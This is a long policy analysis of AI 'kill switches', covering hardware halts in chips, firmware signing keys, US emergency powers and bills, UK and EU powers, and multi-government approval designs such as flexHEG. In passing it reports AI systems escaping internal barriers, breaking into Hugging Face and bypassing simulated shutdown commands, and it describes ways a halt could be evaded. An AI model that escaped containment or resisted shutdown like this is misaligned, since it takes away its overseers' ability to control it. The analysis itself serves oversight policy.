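Other critics worry less about theft than about what happens when someone uses the switch. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* describes a rogue AI that disables air traffic control while planes are in the air, attacks the electricity grid and locks its controllers out of its servers, and it dismisses the scenario as science fiction that makes for bad policy. It opposes a bill on AI systems, but the worry also applies to chips. If air traffic controllers or grid operators depended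 on AI running on the halted chips, the halt could cause some of the damage it was meant to prevent. It could also stop the AI tools that defenders were using against the attack.

Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* that a sudden shutdown could disrupt businesses overnight, because they have built AI models into their daily work. He thinks the switch could cause economic harm if someone triggered it "too aggressively or without clear standards". Darren Guccione of Keeper Security expects smaller companies to suffer more, because they are more likely to depend on the same few models. Both men work for companies that sell security products. Barlet also thinks clear rules could make businesses more willing to adopt AI, so he objects only to a badly governed switch.

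Whether these risks outweigh the benefits depends partly on how often a hardware halt would succeed where ordinary measures fail. Suppose, for illustration, that each year brings a 5% chance of an emergency that calls for a halt, and that operators would cut the power themselves in nine cases out of ten. The halt key would make a difference in 0.5% of years. If the key also had a 1% yearly chance of causing a false halt, it would cause harm twice as often as it helped. It would still be worth having if a missed halt did more than twice as much harm as a false one.

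People who think runaway AI could kill everyone will find that condition easy to meet, so for them the argument against a halt key has to rest on the 0.5% figure. An opponent could say the true figure is close to zero, because operators of known data centers would cooperate and operators of hidden ones would find a way around the switch. Petrie's licences are an untested attempt to stop hidden operators from doing so.

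### Leaving the switch with the companies

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, supports requiring a switch but not giving the government control of it. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that his AI Emergency Button Act, which the Senate declined to fast-track in September 2026, would require developers of advanced models to install a switch and let them decide when to use it. According to NDTV Profit, he compares it to the safety shutoffs on heavy machinery and jet skis, which the manufacturer must install and the operator uses.

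There are good reasons to leave the decision with companies. A developer's engineers are likely to see the fault first. They can stop one training run or withdraw one model, whereas a chip-level halt stops everything on the chip. They can also act at any hour without having to convince an outside official. If a government can't stop the chips, it can't use a halt to punish a company it dislikes.

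But the same company loses money every hour its systems are down, and its competitors may keep running theirs. It also has to notice the problem first. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several experimental models had got past internal barriers meant to keep them off the internet, and NDTV Profit reports that later internal reviews found previously undetected vulnerabilities at other companies, including Anthropic and Meta. Many businesses that use AI are no better prepared. ITPro reports that 79% of the 459 security and compliance professionals surveyed by the software company Kiteworks lacked a tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time, compared with the 60% Kiteworks had forecast.

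Some AI models have also bypassed simulated shutdown commands in controlled experiments to finish a task. A halt in the chip wouldn't need the model to obey, but a person would still have to order it, and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton warns that a superintelligent system could persuade its operators to leave it running. That objection is stronger against a company where one executive decides, because with a 4-of-7 quorum for stop messages, the system would have to persuade four keyholders not to sign.

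Senator Rand Paul, who blocked Kennedy's request, objected to how much the mandate might cover. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. A rule about chips would avoid that question, since it could list the chip models it covers, but the halt would be less targeted.

### What each company can stop today

Without any new hardware, three kinds of company can already stop parts of an AI system.

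| Company | What it can stop | What it can't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker | New sales, technical support and future updates | Chips it has already delivered, unless their owners install something that disables them |
| Cloud operator | A customer's account, network connection and computing jobs, and the power to its own machines | The customer's work on another provider's machines |
| Model developer | Its own training runs and users' access to models that it hosts | Copies of a published model on other people's machines |

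Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore, show the limit of a chipmaker's power. US authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed smuggled chips to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee in December 2026 that the company's general counsel had put Megaspeed on a no-sale list after Nvidia was obstructed when it tried to inspect some shipments, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips. The ban prevents new sales but doesn't stop the chips Megaspeed already has.

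Cloud operators have the most direct control, because they run the machines. If a developer trained a dangerous model in a known data center and refused to stop, the operator could end the job or switch off the racks. If the developer owned the data center, the only other company that could step in would be the electricity supplier. If the developer spread its work over several providers, those providers would have to act together.

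Model developers can cut off access quickly, but only to what they host. NDTV Profit notes that open models and systems on outside hardware may be beyond the original developer's control. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI runs on phones, laptops and company networks, and that someone would have to find all of it before shutting it down.

Together, these companies could probably stop a training run in a known data center faster than any licence scheme could, but none of them could stop smuggled chips in a building that nobody has identified. Nvidia says it will track chips and check customers' sites after delivery, but the police or a regulator would still have to go and switch off any diverted chip.

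### The key that vendors already hold

Nvidia's position has a serious difficulty, which is that the company already holds a key that could in principle disable its chips. Because of secure boot, an H100 accepts only firmware that Nvidia has signed. Nvidia could use that to stop the chip without adding any circuit to it:

1. Engineers write a firmware version that refuses to compute, perhaps only after a certain date or on chips with certain serial numbers.
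2. The company signs it with the key that it uses for ordinary updates.
3. The owner installs the update.
4. When the chip restarts, it finds a valid signature and loads the firmware. It then stops computing.

The chip's check is the same whether the update repairs a fault or disables the device. Sharma reports that companies typically disable chips remotely through software, firmware or licensing, without cutting the power. A chip can already shut itself down when it gets too hot, and firmware may take part in that decision. But Sharma also says that not every chip has a remote kill switch, and that the maker has to build one in deliberately. He knows of no widely documented case in which Nvidia, AMD or Intel acknowledged remotely disabling a customer's chips over an export violation.

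So Nvidia may be right that its chips contain no kill switch and still have the means to make one. Of the five powers needed for a halt, it has the signing key and it designed the check, but it lacks a reliable way to deliver the halt. Anyone who stole the signing key would have the same means, as thieves of other vendors' keys have shown.

Nvidia could reply that a halt sent as a firmware update works only if owners install it. The company says it supports its GPUs with software and patches "with the user's knowledge and consent", and an owner who distrusts an update can keep the old firmware or try the new version on one machine. Smugglers would have good reason to refuse the update, so this method would work worst against the people a government most wants to stop, and it could take weeks to reach everyone else.

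The option to refuse firmware updates protects a suspicious owner better than an ordinary one. Customers can't usually tell what signed firmware will do, so accepting an update doesn't mean they have agreed to everything in it. Testing an update on one machine first wouldn't reveal a halt set for a later date. Owners who refuse all updates leave known security holes open, and a company that rents accelerators from a cloud provider doesn't choose the firmware at all.

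A stronger argument against a built-in halt key is that it adds risks that firmware signing doesn't have. If Nvidia lost its firmware key, installed chips would keep running on the firmware they have, but chips that need operating licences would stop if the licensing key were lost. Stop messages avoid this problem, but they would reach the chip without the owner's agreement. A thief with the stop key could therefore halt chips in seconds, while a thief with the firmware key would first have to get owners to install an update.

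The industry could also argue that giving up firmware signing would make chips less safe, because an attacker could then load malicious firmware. The latent power that comes with signing would then be unavoidable in chips that can be repaired, and a halt key would add a second danger. That's a fair argument against adding a halt key, but it doesn't support Nvidia's broader claim, in one of its headings, that "single-point controls are always a bad idea", because the firmware key is itself a single-point control. Without a halt feature, a single company would still hold that key, and it would still be unsettled who may order its use.

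A chipmaker that wanted to give up the power could build chips that require two signatures on new firmware, its own and the owner's. The owner would register a public key when buying the chip. Neither the chipmaker nor a thief with its key could then change the firmware without the owner's signature. The owner would need access to the source code, or an auditor who had it, to know what they were approving. The design would also prevent anyone from adding operating licences to a hostile owner's chips by firmware update, so a government that wanted a halt mechanism would have to get it built into the hardware before the chips were sold.

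## The case for a national authority, and what the law allows now

A government that got a halt mechanism built into accelerators would still need legal authority to order its use. Supporters of a public decision-maker mostly have AI models in mind, and their bills bind the companies that run those models. Their reasons also apply to chips, as do most of the objections.

### The argument for a public decision-maker

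An AI company that keeps a dangerous system running can harm people who are not its customers and have no influence over its managers. A cabinet secretary who orders a halt answers to the president, Congress and the courts, and voters can punish a government that fails to order one. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, says no statute guarantees that companies can shut down a model that malfunctions or escapes human control, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

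At least one of those companies, the AI developer Anthropic, wants the government to have more power. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessors found unacceptable risks. He also asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions" (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

A government may also know more than any single company. Its intelligence agencies watch foreign laboratories and hackers, and it can collect warnings from rival companies that wouldn't share them with each other. One official can act without the negotiations a group would need, and can bind every company at once. A company that halts alone risks losing customers to its competitors, and an order that stops them all removes that risk.

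These advantages disappear if the government doesn't notice the emergency. One critic quoted by Computer Weekly calls detection "the real bottleneck". He adds that nobody has settled who would give the order, how quickly they would have to act, or how to handle a false alarm that shuts down an essential service.

Officials might also see the warning and dismiss it. On 14 September 2026 President Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). If the president's subordinates alone could order a halt, his scepticism could prevent one.

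Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, told Reason (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026) that the government is "very unlikely" to use a shutdown power fast enough to solve a crisis and far more likely to use it wrongly. He also thinks companies would do no more than the official requirement and stop competing on safety.

In June 2026 the White House issued a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, on the AI that American forces use. It requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable such a system without the government's knowledge and approval, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. A company-held halt key that worked on military chips would conflict with that policy, but a government-held key would not. However, a government that held the key might exempt its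 own chips even if they were the source of the danger.

### The Anthropic order of June 2026

The best test of these arguments came a week after the memorandum. On 2 June President Trump had signed an executive order that invited developers to let the government examine advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The scheme was voluntary, and the order expressly did not create mandatory licensing, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). Anthropic gave officials an early look at Fable 5, a public version of its more powerful model Mythos 5. Anthropic had added safeguards to stop Fable 5 from doing cybersecurity tasks.

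Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around those safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with the White House, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Just Security. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the technique could help make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the tester had found only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

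At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He wrote that, until further notice, Anthropic needed a licence to give either model to any foreign person anywhere. He threatened civil and criminal penalties but gave no reason for the restriction, according to Bloomberg's account in Business Standard. HSF Kramer says the department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply.

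Lutnick's letter left Americans free to use the models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched off both models worldwide. The ban also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company called the order disproportionate and said that regulators would essentially stop all new releases by leading developers if they applied the same standard to everyone.

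Technical staff from Anthropic met Commerce officials the following Monday. On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American organisations, and on 30 June, 18 days after the letter, it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic said it would start restoring access the next day, CNA reported. Meanwhile, the company had changed its privacy policy to let it collect users' citizenship and nationality.

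The episode is good evidence that a government can stop a commercial AI service within hours. It is weaker evidence that a government can stop accelerators, because the chips that had run Fable 5 remained available for Anthropic's other models. Commerce also had no shutoff mechanism of its own. It relied on Anthropic, which ran its models centrally, faced prosecution if it refused and had filed for a stock market listing a few weeks earlier. A GPU smuggler would have had less reason to obey.

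It also weakens the claim that a government would decide impartially. The administration had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company tried to limit how the military used its models, and the two were already fighting in court. Rozenshtein writes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. This doesn't prove that the order was retaliation, and Sacks described it as a reluctant last resort, but Lutnick had given no reasons that an outsider could check.

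OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, raised a related worry after the company limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. He accepted the idea of extensive safety testing but disliked the government "picking the customers".

### What an "is informed" letter can and can't do

Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks Commerce most likely relied on the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which it issues under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security usually has to publish a new rule before it can control a product. It can act faster by informing one company by letter that a particular export needs a licence. The requirement takes effect at once, without public comment. The bureau had used these "is informed" letters to restrict Nvidia's sales of advanced chips to China.

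The regulations cover technology as well as goods. If a company shows controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country, called a deemed export. That explains how a letter about exports could reach an engineer in San Francisco. It is less clear that it could reach an ordinary customer, and Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that Commerce might have meant to control:

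- **The model's weights**, the billions of numbers that make up the model. They fit the regulations best, because whoever has them can run a copy. But customers who use a model over the internet never receive the weights, so this reading would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign staff.
- **Dangerous outputs**, such as working instructions for a cyberattack. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which arguably includes such text. That would justify blocking those answers, and it would justify a complete ban only if Anthropic's filters didn't work.
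- **Any use of the running model.** Lutnick's order seems to have gone this far, and here its legal basis is weakest.

A foreigner who uses American software over the internet receives a service, and regulators haven't traditionally treated that as an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. The House would have had little need for the bill if existing law already covered that use. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls the order an "unprecedented use of export control laws".

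Rozenshtein considers the legal framework plausible on its face. His main objection is that the government acted without a standard. The letter didn't specify how dangerous a model has to be, what evidence the government needs or what the company must fix to get its model back. Anthropic therefore had to negotiate to get its model back, and other developers couldn't learn from the case where the limit is. He wants Congress to set meaningful standards and a defined process if the government is going to switch models on and off. A hardware halt would need the same, because an operator who didn't know why the chips had stopped couldn't remove the cause.

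The letter would be a poor way to stop chips in the United States. An American company that trains a model on its own accelerators in Texas, with American staff, isn't exporting anything. Commerce could forbid Nvidia to ship more chips abroad, and it could perhaps forbid the company to share the model with foreign employees, but the export regulations wouldn't let it order the accelerators shut down.

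Courts would have limited power to intervene. Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 Act from the general statute that lets people challenge agency decisions as arbitrary. A company could still argue that Commerce had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Anthropic cooperated and didn't sue. Legion, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued over its lost access, but Commerce lifted the controls within days of the press reporting the case.

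### Other powers an American president might try

Congress has given the president and cabinet several emergency powers, none of them written with AI accelerators in mind.

| Power | Could it stop chips inside the US? | Who signs | How fast | What a court could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) | Only with a foreign threat and a foreign interest in the property | President, then usually Treasury or Commerce | Same day | Block an order that goes beyond the Act's wording |
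| Section 706, Communications Act | It could cut network links, in war or under threat of war | President | Same day | Decide whether the facility is covered; award compensation |
| Defense Production Act | Perhaps, by reassigning computing capacity | President or a delegated department | Untested | Decide whether a halt counts as allocation |
| Grid emergency orders | It could cut the outside power supply, perhaps | Energy Secretary | Hours | Review the order afterwards |
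| Inherent presidential power | Doubtful if Congress hasn't agreed | President | Same day | Forbid the action, as in 1952 |

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 lets a president who has declared a national emergency block or prohibit dealings in property, including its use. The threat must come wholly or substantially from abroad, and a foreign country or national must have some interest in the property. The law could cover a Chinese company's AI chips in a Virginia data center. It probably wouldn't cover an American laboratory that lost control of its own model on its own chips, although government lawyers might cite foreign investors or customers as the foreign interest.

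In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the Act doesn't authorise tariffs, rejecting the government's argument that a power to "regulate" imports included a power to tax them. The ruling left in place the Act's express powers to block and prohibit, so it doesn't rule out an order against foreign-owned chips. But it suggests that the Court would resist reading a law about foreign dealings as a general power to stop computers.

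Judges can also quickly block orders made under this law. In September 2020 a federal judge stopped the first part of a ban on the video app TikTok hours before it was due to start. He found that the government had probably exceeded its authority under the Act, which exempts the exchange of information and personal communications. A company could claim the same exemption against an order meant to suppress a model's answers, but the argument would be weak against an order that stopped chips regardless of what they were computing.

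Section 706 of the Communications Act lets a president close or take control of any wire communication facility after proclaiming a state or threat of war. In other national emergencies, the power covers only radio stations and some devices that emit radio waves, so a peacetime accident at an AI laboratory wouldn't give the president power over cables. Even in wartime, cutting a data center off from the internet wouldn't stop a training run inside it. Under Petrie's off-switch design, described earlier, chips cut off this way would stop once their licences ran out, but only if nobody carried in new ones.

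The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, lets the president put defence orders ahead of other work and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. Government lawyers could argue that this includes assigning a data center's capacity to the government, which could then leave it idle. That argument is strained, because Congress wrote the law to get things made. Still, the Act protects companies from damages claims for obeying an order, and a cloud operator that stopped a customer's job might want that protection.

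Hegseth reportedly threatened in February 2026 to use the Act against Anthropic to make the company accept any lawful military use of its models. The Defense Department didn't carry out the threat and turned to the supply-chain label instead. The dispute shows that officials see the Act as leverage over AI developers, but it offers no precedent for a halt because Hegseth wanted to expand the models' use. Most of the Act's powers also lapse unless Congress periodically renews them.

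**Grid emergency orders.** Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Energy Secretary order power plants and utilities to generate or deliver electricity in an emergency. A newer provision, section 215A, comes closer to authorizing a halt. If the president declares in writing that a cyberattack or physical attack threatens the grid, the secretary can order whatever emergency measures are needed to protect it, without a hearing, for 15 days at a time. If a rogue AI were attacking the grid, the secretary could plausibly order utilities to disconnect the data center it ran in.

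If the AI were doing something else, such as designing a pathogen, the provision wouldn't apply. Many data centers also have diesel generators and could run without the grid until their fuel ran out. During a winter storm in January 2026, the Energy Department authorised grid operators to have data centers switch to their generators, which relieved the grid without stopping the computers.

**Inherent power.** A president might claim that the Constitution itself allows an emergency halt. The main precedent is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him six to three. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action and weakest when Congress opposes it. When Congress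 has said nothing, the president acts in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", where the legality of the action depends on circumstances.

A hardware halt would fall into that middle zone today. Opponents would point out that members of Congress keep introducing bills to create a shutdown power, which suggests that the president doesn't have one. Their argument would be stronger if Congress had voted such a power down, because in the 1952 steel seizure case the justices gave weight to Congress's earlier refusal to allow such seizures.

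*Youngstown* also shows that a court remedy can come late. The Court ruled 55 days after Truman's order, and the government controlled the mills for most of that time. If a president halted the country's AI chips without authority, companies would have suffered most of the damage before the Supreme Court could decide. A trial judge might act sooner, but few judges would want to restart the chips on the first day if the government said the danger was real.

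None of these powers clearly lets an official stop a domestic company's chips within hours. The government could still ask, and a company might agree, as OpenAI did over GPT-5.6. If it refused, officials would have to choose the closest-fitting statute and defend that choice later. Forcing someone to sign a halt order is a separate matter that involves the All Writs Act of 1789 and its limits.

### The bills in Congress

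The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would fill part of this gap. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in the US House of Representatives on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. The secretary of Homeland Security would decide on a shutdown, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence.

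The secretary could issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill defines four kinds:

1. A system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
2. Its unintended conduct kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
3. The system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
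4. It pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, for example by gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

The bill covers a system if developing it took more than $100 million of computing power at cloud prices, and if its operator offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt. Covered operators would have to keep the ability to stop a model from answering, cut off users and shut the model down.

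An order would have to be proportionate to the incident, so officials might start by limiting access. The company would carry out the order "as soon as practicable", preserve the model's weights and records, and confirm that it had complied. Federal staff could check on site. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* reports that the department would get neither its own shutdown button nor access to developers' servers. Of the five powers needed for a halt, the bill would give the government the power to decide and leave the rest to the company.

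The bill has a better appeals process than the June order had. A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the secretary would have five days to answer. No answer would count as a refusal, so the company would know the result within a week. The order would stay in force throughout, and the company could challenge it in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

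Fines could reach $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, but only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. A system that earned more than $7.3 billion a year would bring in over $20 million a day, so its owner could pay the maximum fine and still take in more than it paid.

The conditions leave significant gaps. Because an incident must already have occurred, the secretary couldn't act on a credible warning alone. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, which is too long if the danger grows by the hour. Read strictly, the revenue test would also exclude any system that wasn't on sale the year before, including Fable 5 in June 2026. CISA could fix this in an annual revision of the definitions, or a court might count revenue from the company's older models.

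The bill's most awkward exclusion is incidents during testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only incidents outside "structured testing", whereas the Hugging Face breach began in an internal test with a model that OpenAI hadn't released. Lawyers could argue that the test had ended once the agents left their controlled environment. But the bill might not cover the breach that prompted it, and it would probably not cover a dangerous training run.

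Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would instead leave the decision with the developers. Rand Paul blocked it on 16 September and offered a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI as an alternative. Kennedy refused, saying another study would cause more delay, Anews reported. Tom Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican, introduced an AI Emergency Button Act in the House eight days later, according to ITPro.

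A third bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development because of an "imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary could issue an order before any harm occurred, but officials would have to judge what counts as imminent. Developers could face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), one of the bill's sponsors.

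| | AI Kill Switch Act | AI Emergency Button Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Homeland Security secretary | The developer | Commerce secretary |
| When | After a covered incident | When the developer judges it necessary | When there is an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Whom it binds | Operators of large commercial AI systems | Sellers of advanced AI models | Developers of advanced models |
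| Progress in 2026 | In a House committee in late November | Blocked in the Senate in September; House bill introduced the same month | Introduced in the House in July; sponsors still revising it in November |

Senate negotiators were also working on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). None of these proposals was law at the start of December. Lieu wanted the House to pass his bill before the session ended on 3 January 2027, after which he would have to reintroduce it. He will then be the fourth-ranking Democrat in a House his party controls, so the bill has better prospects in 2027 than most bills that stall in committee.

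All three bills would apply to companies that develop or operate AI models. None would require chipmakers to build a halt mechanism, and none specifies who should hold a signing key. Lieu's bill comes closest to addressing hardware, with a clause that asks CISA to consider requiring companies to be able to reduce the computing power they allocate to a model. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warns that it remains unclear who can order a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. A bill on chips would have to settle these questions in more detail, because one halt order could stop the work of many unrelated customers.

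### Britain and the European Union

In Britain, Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, has proposed something closer to a hardware halt. His amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would give the government emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems, and data centers that threatened national security, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. Shutting down a data center would stop its chips without a signing key or a new kind of chip. But closing a large one could do more harm than stopping one model, because it would also cut off every other customer in the building.

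British ministers already have a broad alternative in the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets the government make emergency regulations, including bans on specified activities, if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare or security. The regulations must be urgently needed and proportionate, and they lapse after seven days unless both houses of Parliament approve them. Ministers could probably use the Act to close a data center, but they would have to draft the regulations during the crisis. The amendment would let them prepare the power in advance.

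The European Union has gone further than either country in giving a public body standing powers over AI models. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 93, it can require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. It can evaluate the model first, and a panel of scientific experts can alert it to dangers. A developer that ignores the Commission faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

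These powers follow published rules, which the June order lacked, and companies can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts. But they suit an investigation better than an emergency, because Article 93 sets no deadline in hours and the Commission may open a dialogue with the developer before it acts. The Commission can remove a model from the European market, but it can't order a laboratory in California to stop training one, and the Act gives it no power to switch off accelerators.

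Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, supports emergency powers for ministers but says they solve only half the problem, because Britain relies on foreign technology companies whose services another government could cut off. His company would gain if customers switched to British suppliers. Other Europeans raised the same concern after the June order, including Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, who said that a country dependent on foreign technology could find itself unplugged overnight. The new powers would let a British minister close a data center in Slough, but not one in Virginia that served British hospitals. The US government could close the Virginia data center without consulting Britain.

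## The case for a halt that several countries must approve

If the US government held the only signing key for a hardware halt, it could stop American-designed accelerators in any country where customers had installed them. It could threaten to do so in a trade dispute or a war, and the threat alone might work. Buyers abroad would have good reason to look for chips without a halt mechanism. In 2025, a Chinese regulator summoned Nvidia merely on suspicion that its chips could be shut down remotely.

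Some researchers therefore want chips to accept new restrictions only when several governments have signed them. Governments that distrust one another have no neutral party to hold a key for them. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes hardware that all sides can inspect, "substituting for the missing trusted third party".

Aarne and Petrie (2025) argue in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that shared control over chips could also reduce the risk of war. A country that is strong militarily but falling behind in AI might attack while it still has the advantage. It would have less reason to do so if no state could rewrite the rules on everyone's chips by itself, because it would keep some say over how others use AI. They also accept that a mechanism trusted by only one government would be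 enough for some purposes, such as enforcing that government's export controls.

### Who signs the rules in flexHEG

FlexHEG, the design that both reports describe, seals each accelerator and its memory in a tamper-resistant enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the accelerator passes through this processor, which can block it. If someone breaks into the enclosure, the device wipes its secrets and blows fuses that permanently disable the accelerator.

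The guarantee processor follows a ruleset in its firmware, which might, for example, forbid training runs above a certain size unless the model passes safety tests. Nvidia alone signs the firmware for its GPUs, but the guarantee processor would accept an update only if enough authorised parties had signed it. The manufacturer would load those parties' public keys during assembly. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) adds that different kinds of update could need different signers. An agreement could therefore make a halt harder to order than to lift, or the reverse.

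Nobody sells such a device. Petrie and Aarne wanted it ready for large-scale use by 2027, but they estimated that accelerators with the device built in would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips in advanced AI development, from the day a manufacturer began work. They think a version added to existing accelerators could come sooner, though an attacker might find it easier to detach.

Each government would also have to believe that no one holds a hidden key to the processor. Aarne and Petrie recall the suspicion that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. They would prefer a joint design in which the partners justify every choice to each other. If rival blocs couldn't cooperate that closely, each could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock down whenever the two processors disagreed. Neither bloc could secretly exempt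 its own chips from the rules, but either could stop the other's chips by hiding a fault in its own processor that made the two disagree.

Inspectors would also test a sample of finished devices. If they took one in a thousand and an attacker had slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, they would have about a 63% chance of picking at least one of them.

### How three approvers would change the rules

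Aarne and Petrie describe a simple system for updating the rules and several ways to vary it. Suppose, for illustration, that the United States, China and the European Union are the approvers, the parties who must sign every change.

Under consensus, the United States, the EU and China must all sign a new ruleset. If the United States and the EU want to ban a training method after an accident and China refuses, the method stays legal. Consensus protects each approver from rules aimed at it, but it lets the approver most willing to take risks decide how cautious everyone is. Adding approvers slows agreement and makes it likely that one of them will accept even more risk. Smaller states could share one approver's seat, which would give them a reason to join.

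**Supermajority.** Members could vote instead, perhaps with unequal numbers of votes. If there are 100 votes and a change needs 70, a state with 31 votes can block any change, because the others have only 69. (Aarne and Petrie put the blocking share at *n* − *k*, which is 30 here, but the others would then have exactly the 70 they need.) The others could outvote a state with fewer votes and pass a rule that slows a chip only it uses, or one meant to force it to share its technology. The major states would therefore probably bargain for enough votes to block changes, which would make them approvers in practice. A state that couldn't tell whether it would one day be the target might still accept voting, because a supermajority could restrain a member that became too powerful.

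Owners could ignore a stricter ruleset by never installing it, so each version would expire after, for example, three months. If the owner hadn't installed a newer version by then, the device would lock down. The first versions might last only a month, so that engineers could correct mistakes quickly. Owners could still delay a new rule until their current version expired. If the approvers signed stricter rules on 10 March and the current firmware expired on 31 May, an owner could keep using the old rules for 82 days.

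If all three had to sign every update, any one of them could shut down all the chips by refusing until the firmware expired. An approver who had secretly found a way around the mechanism could use this to stop everyone else's chips while its own kept running. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let some of the approvers extend the life of the current version.

It's difficult to choose how many approvers must sign an extension of the rules. If one signature is enough, the United States could agree to stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centers. If an extension needs two signatures, any two approvers can refuse and make demands of the third. Chips could report which version of the rules they were running, but an owner might claim that the missing chips had been lost in transit. Another possible remedy is keeping each approver's key in a device that numbers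 its signatures and refuses to sign conflicting versions, but nobody has worked out the details.

**Vetoes.** Some people might want a single approver to be able to halt all AI chips, on the grounds that advanced AI affects the whole world and should go ahead only with every major party's consent. Aarne and Petrie think this would be more practical if the veto covered only chips used for AI research. A hospital could then keep running a finished model while the approvers disagreed.

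When its firmware expired, a chip could fall back on a permanent baseline ruleset of minimum rules instead of locking down. These might allow any computation in a small cluster with slow network links, along with particular models that the authorities had already approved as safe. Aarne and Petrie compare this to a bill of rights. A university with 16 accelerators, for example, could keep working during a dispute in which the approvers signed nothing. An outvoted country could also reject a new ruleset and use the baseline, although a major power would be unlikely to accept being shut out of advanced research indefinitely. The baseline would be hard to build into early versions of flexHEG.

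Approvers might also want to rule out certain future rules. It's hard to write "no rule may disadvantage a particular state" precisely enough for a chip to check. A ratchet, which lets the rules become only more permissive, is simpler. The approvers could raise a limit on training runs but never lower it, even if they later learned that it was too high. The designers could create a ratchet by leaving out forced updates, since owners would install only the versions that gave them more freedom.

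A ratchet protects buyers from a halt power added after the sale. But it also prevents the approvers from adding one in an emergency or forcing owners to fix a security flaw. Aarne and Petrie think a ratchet could suit the period after a major accident, when governments might first ban all large computations and then permit those they found safe.

### What this means for a halt

With these three approvers, a three-month lifetime and two signatures needed for an extension, updates could stop the chips in two ways. Some versions of flexHEG would add a third, through operating licences.

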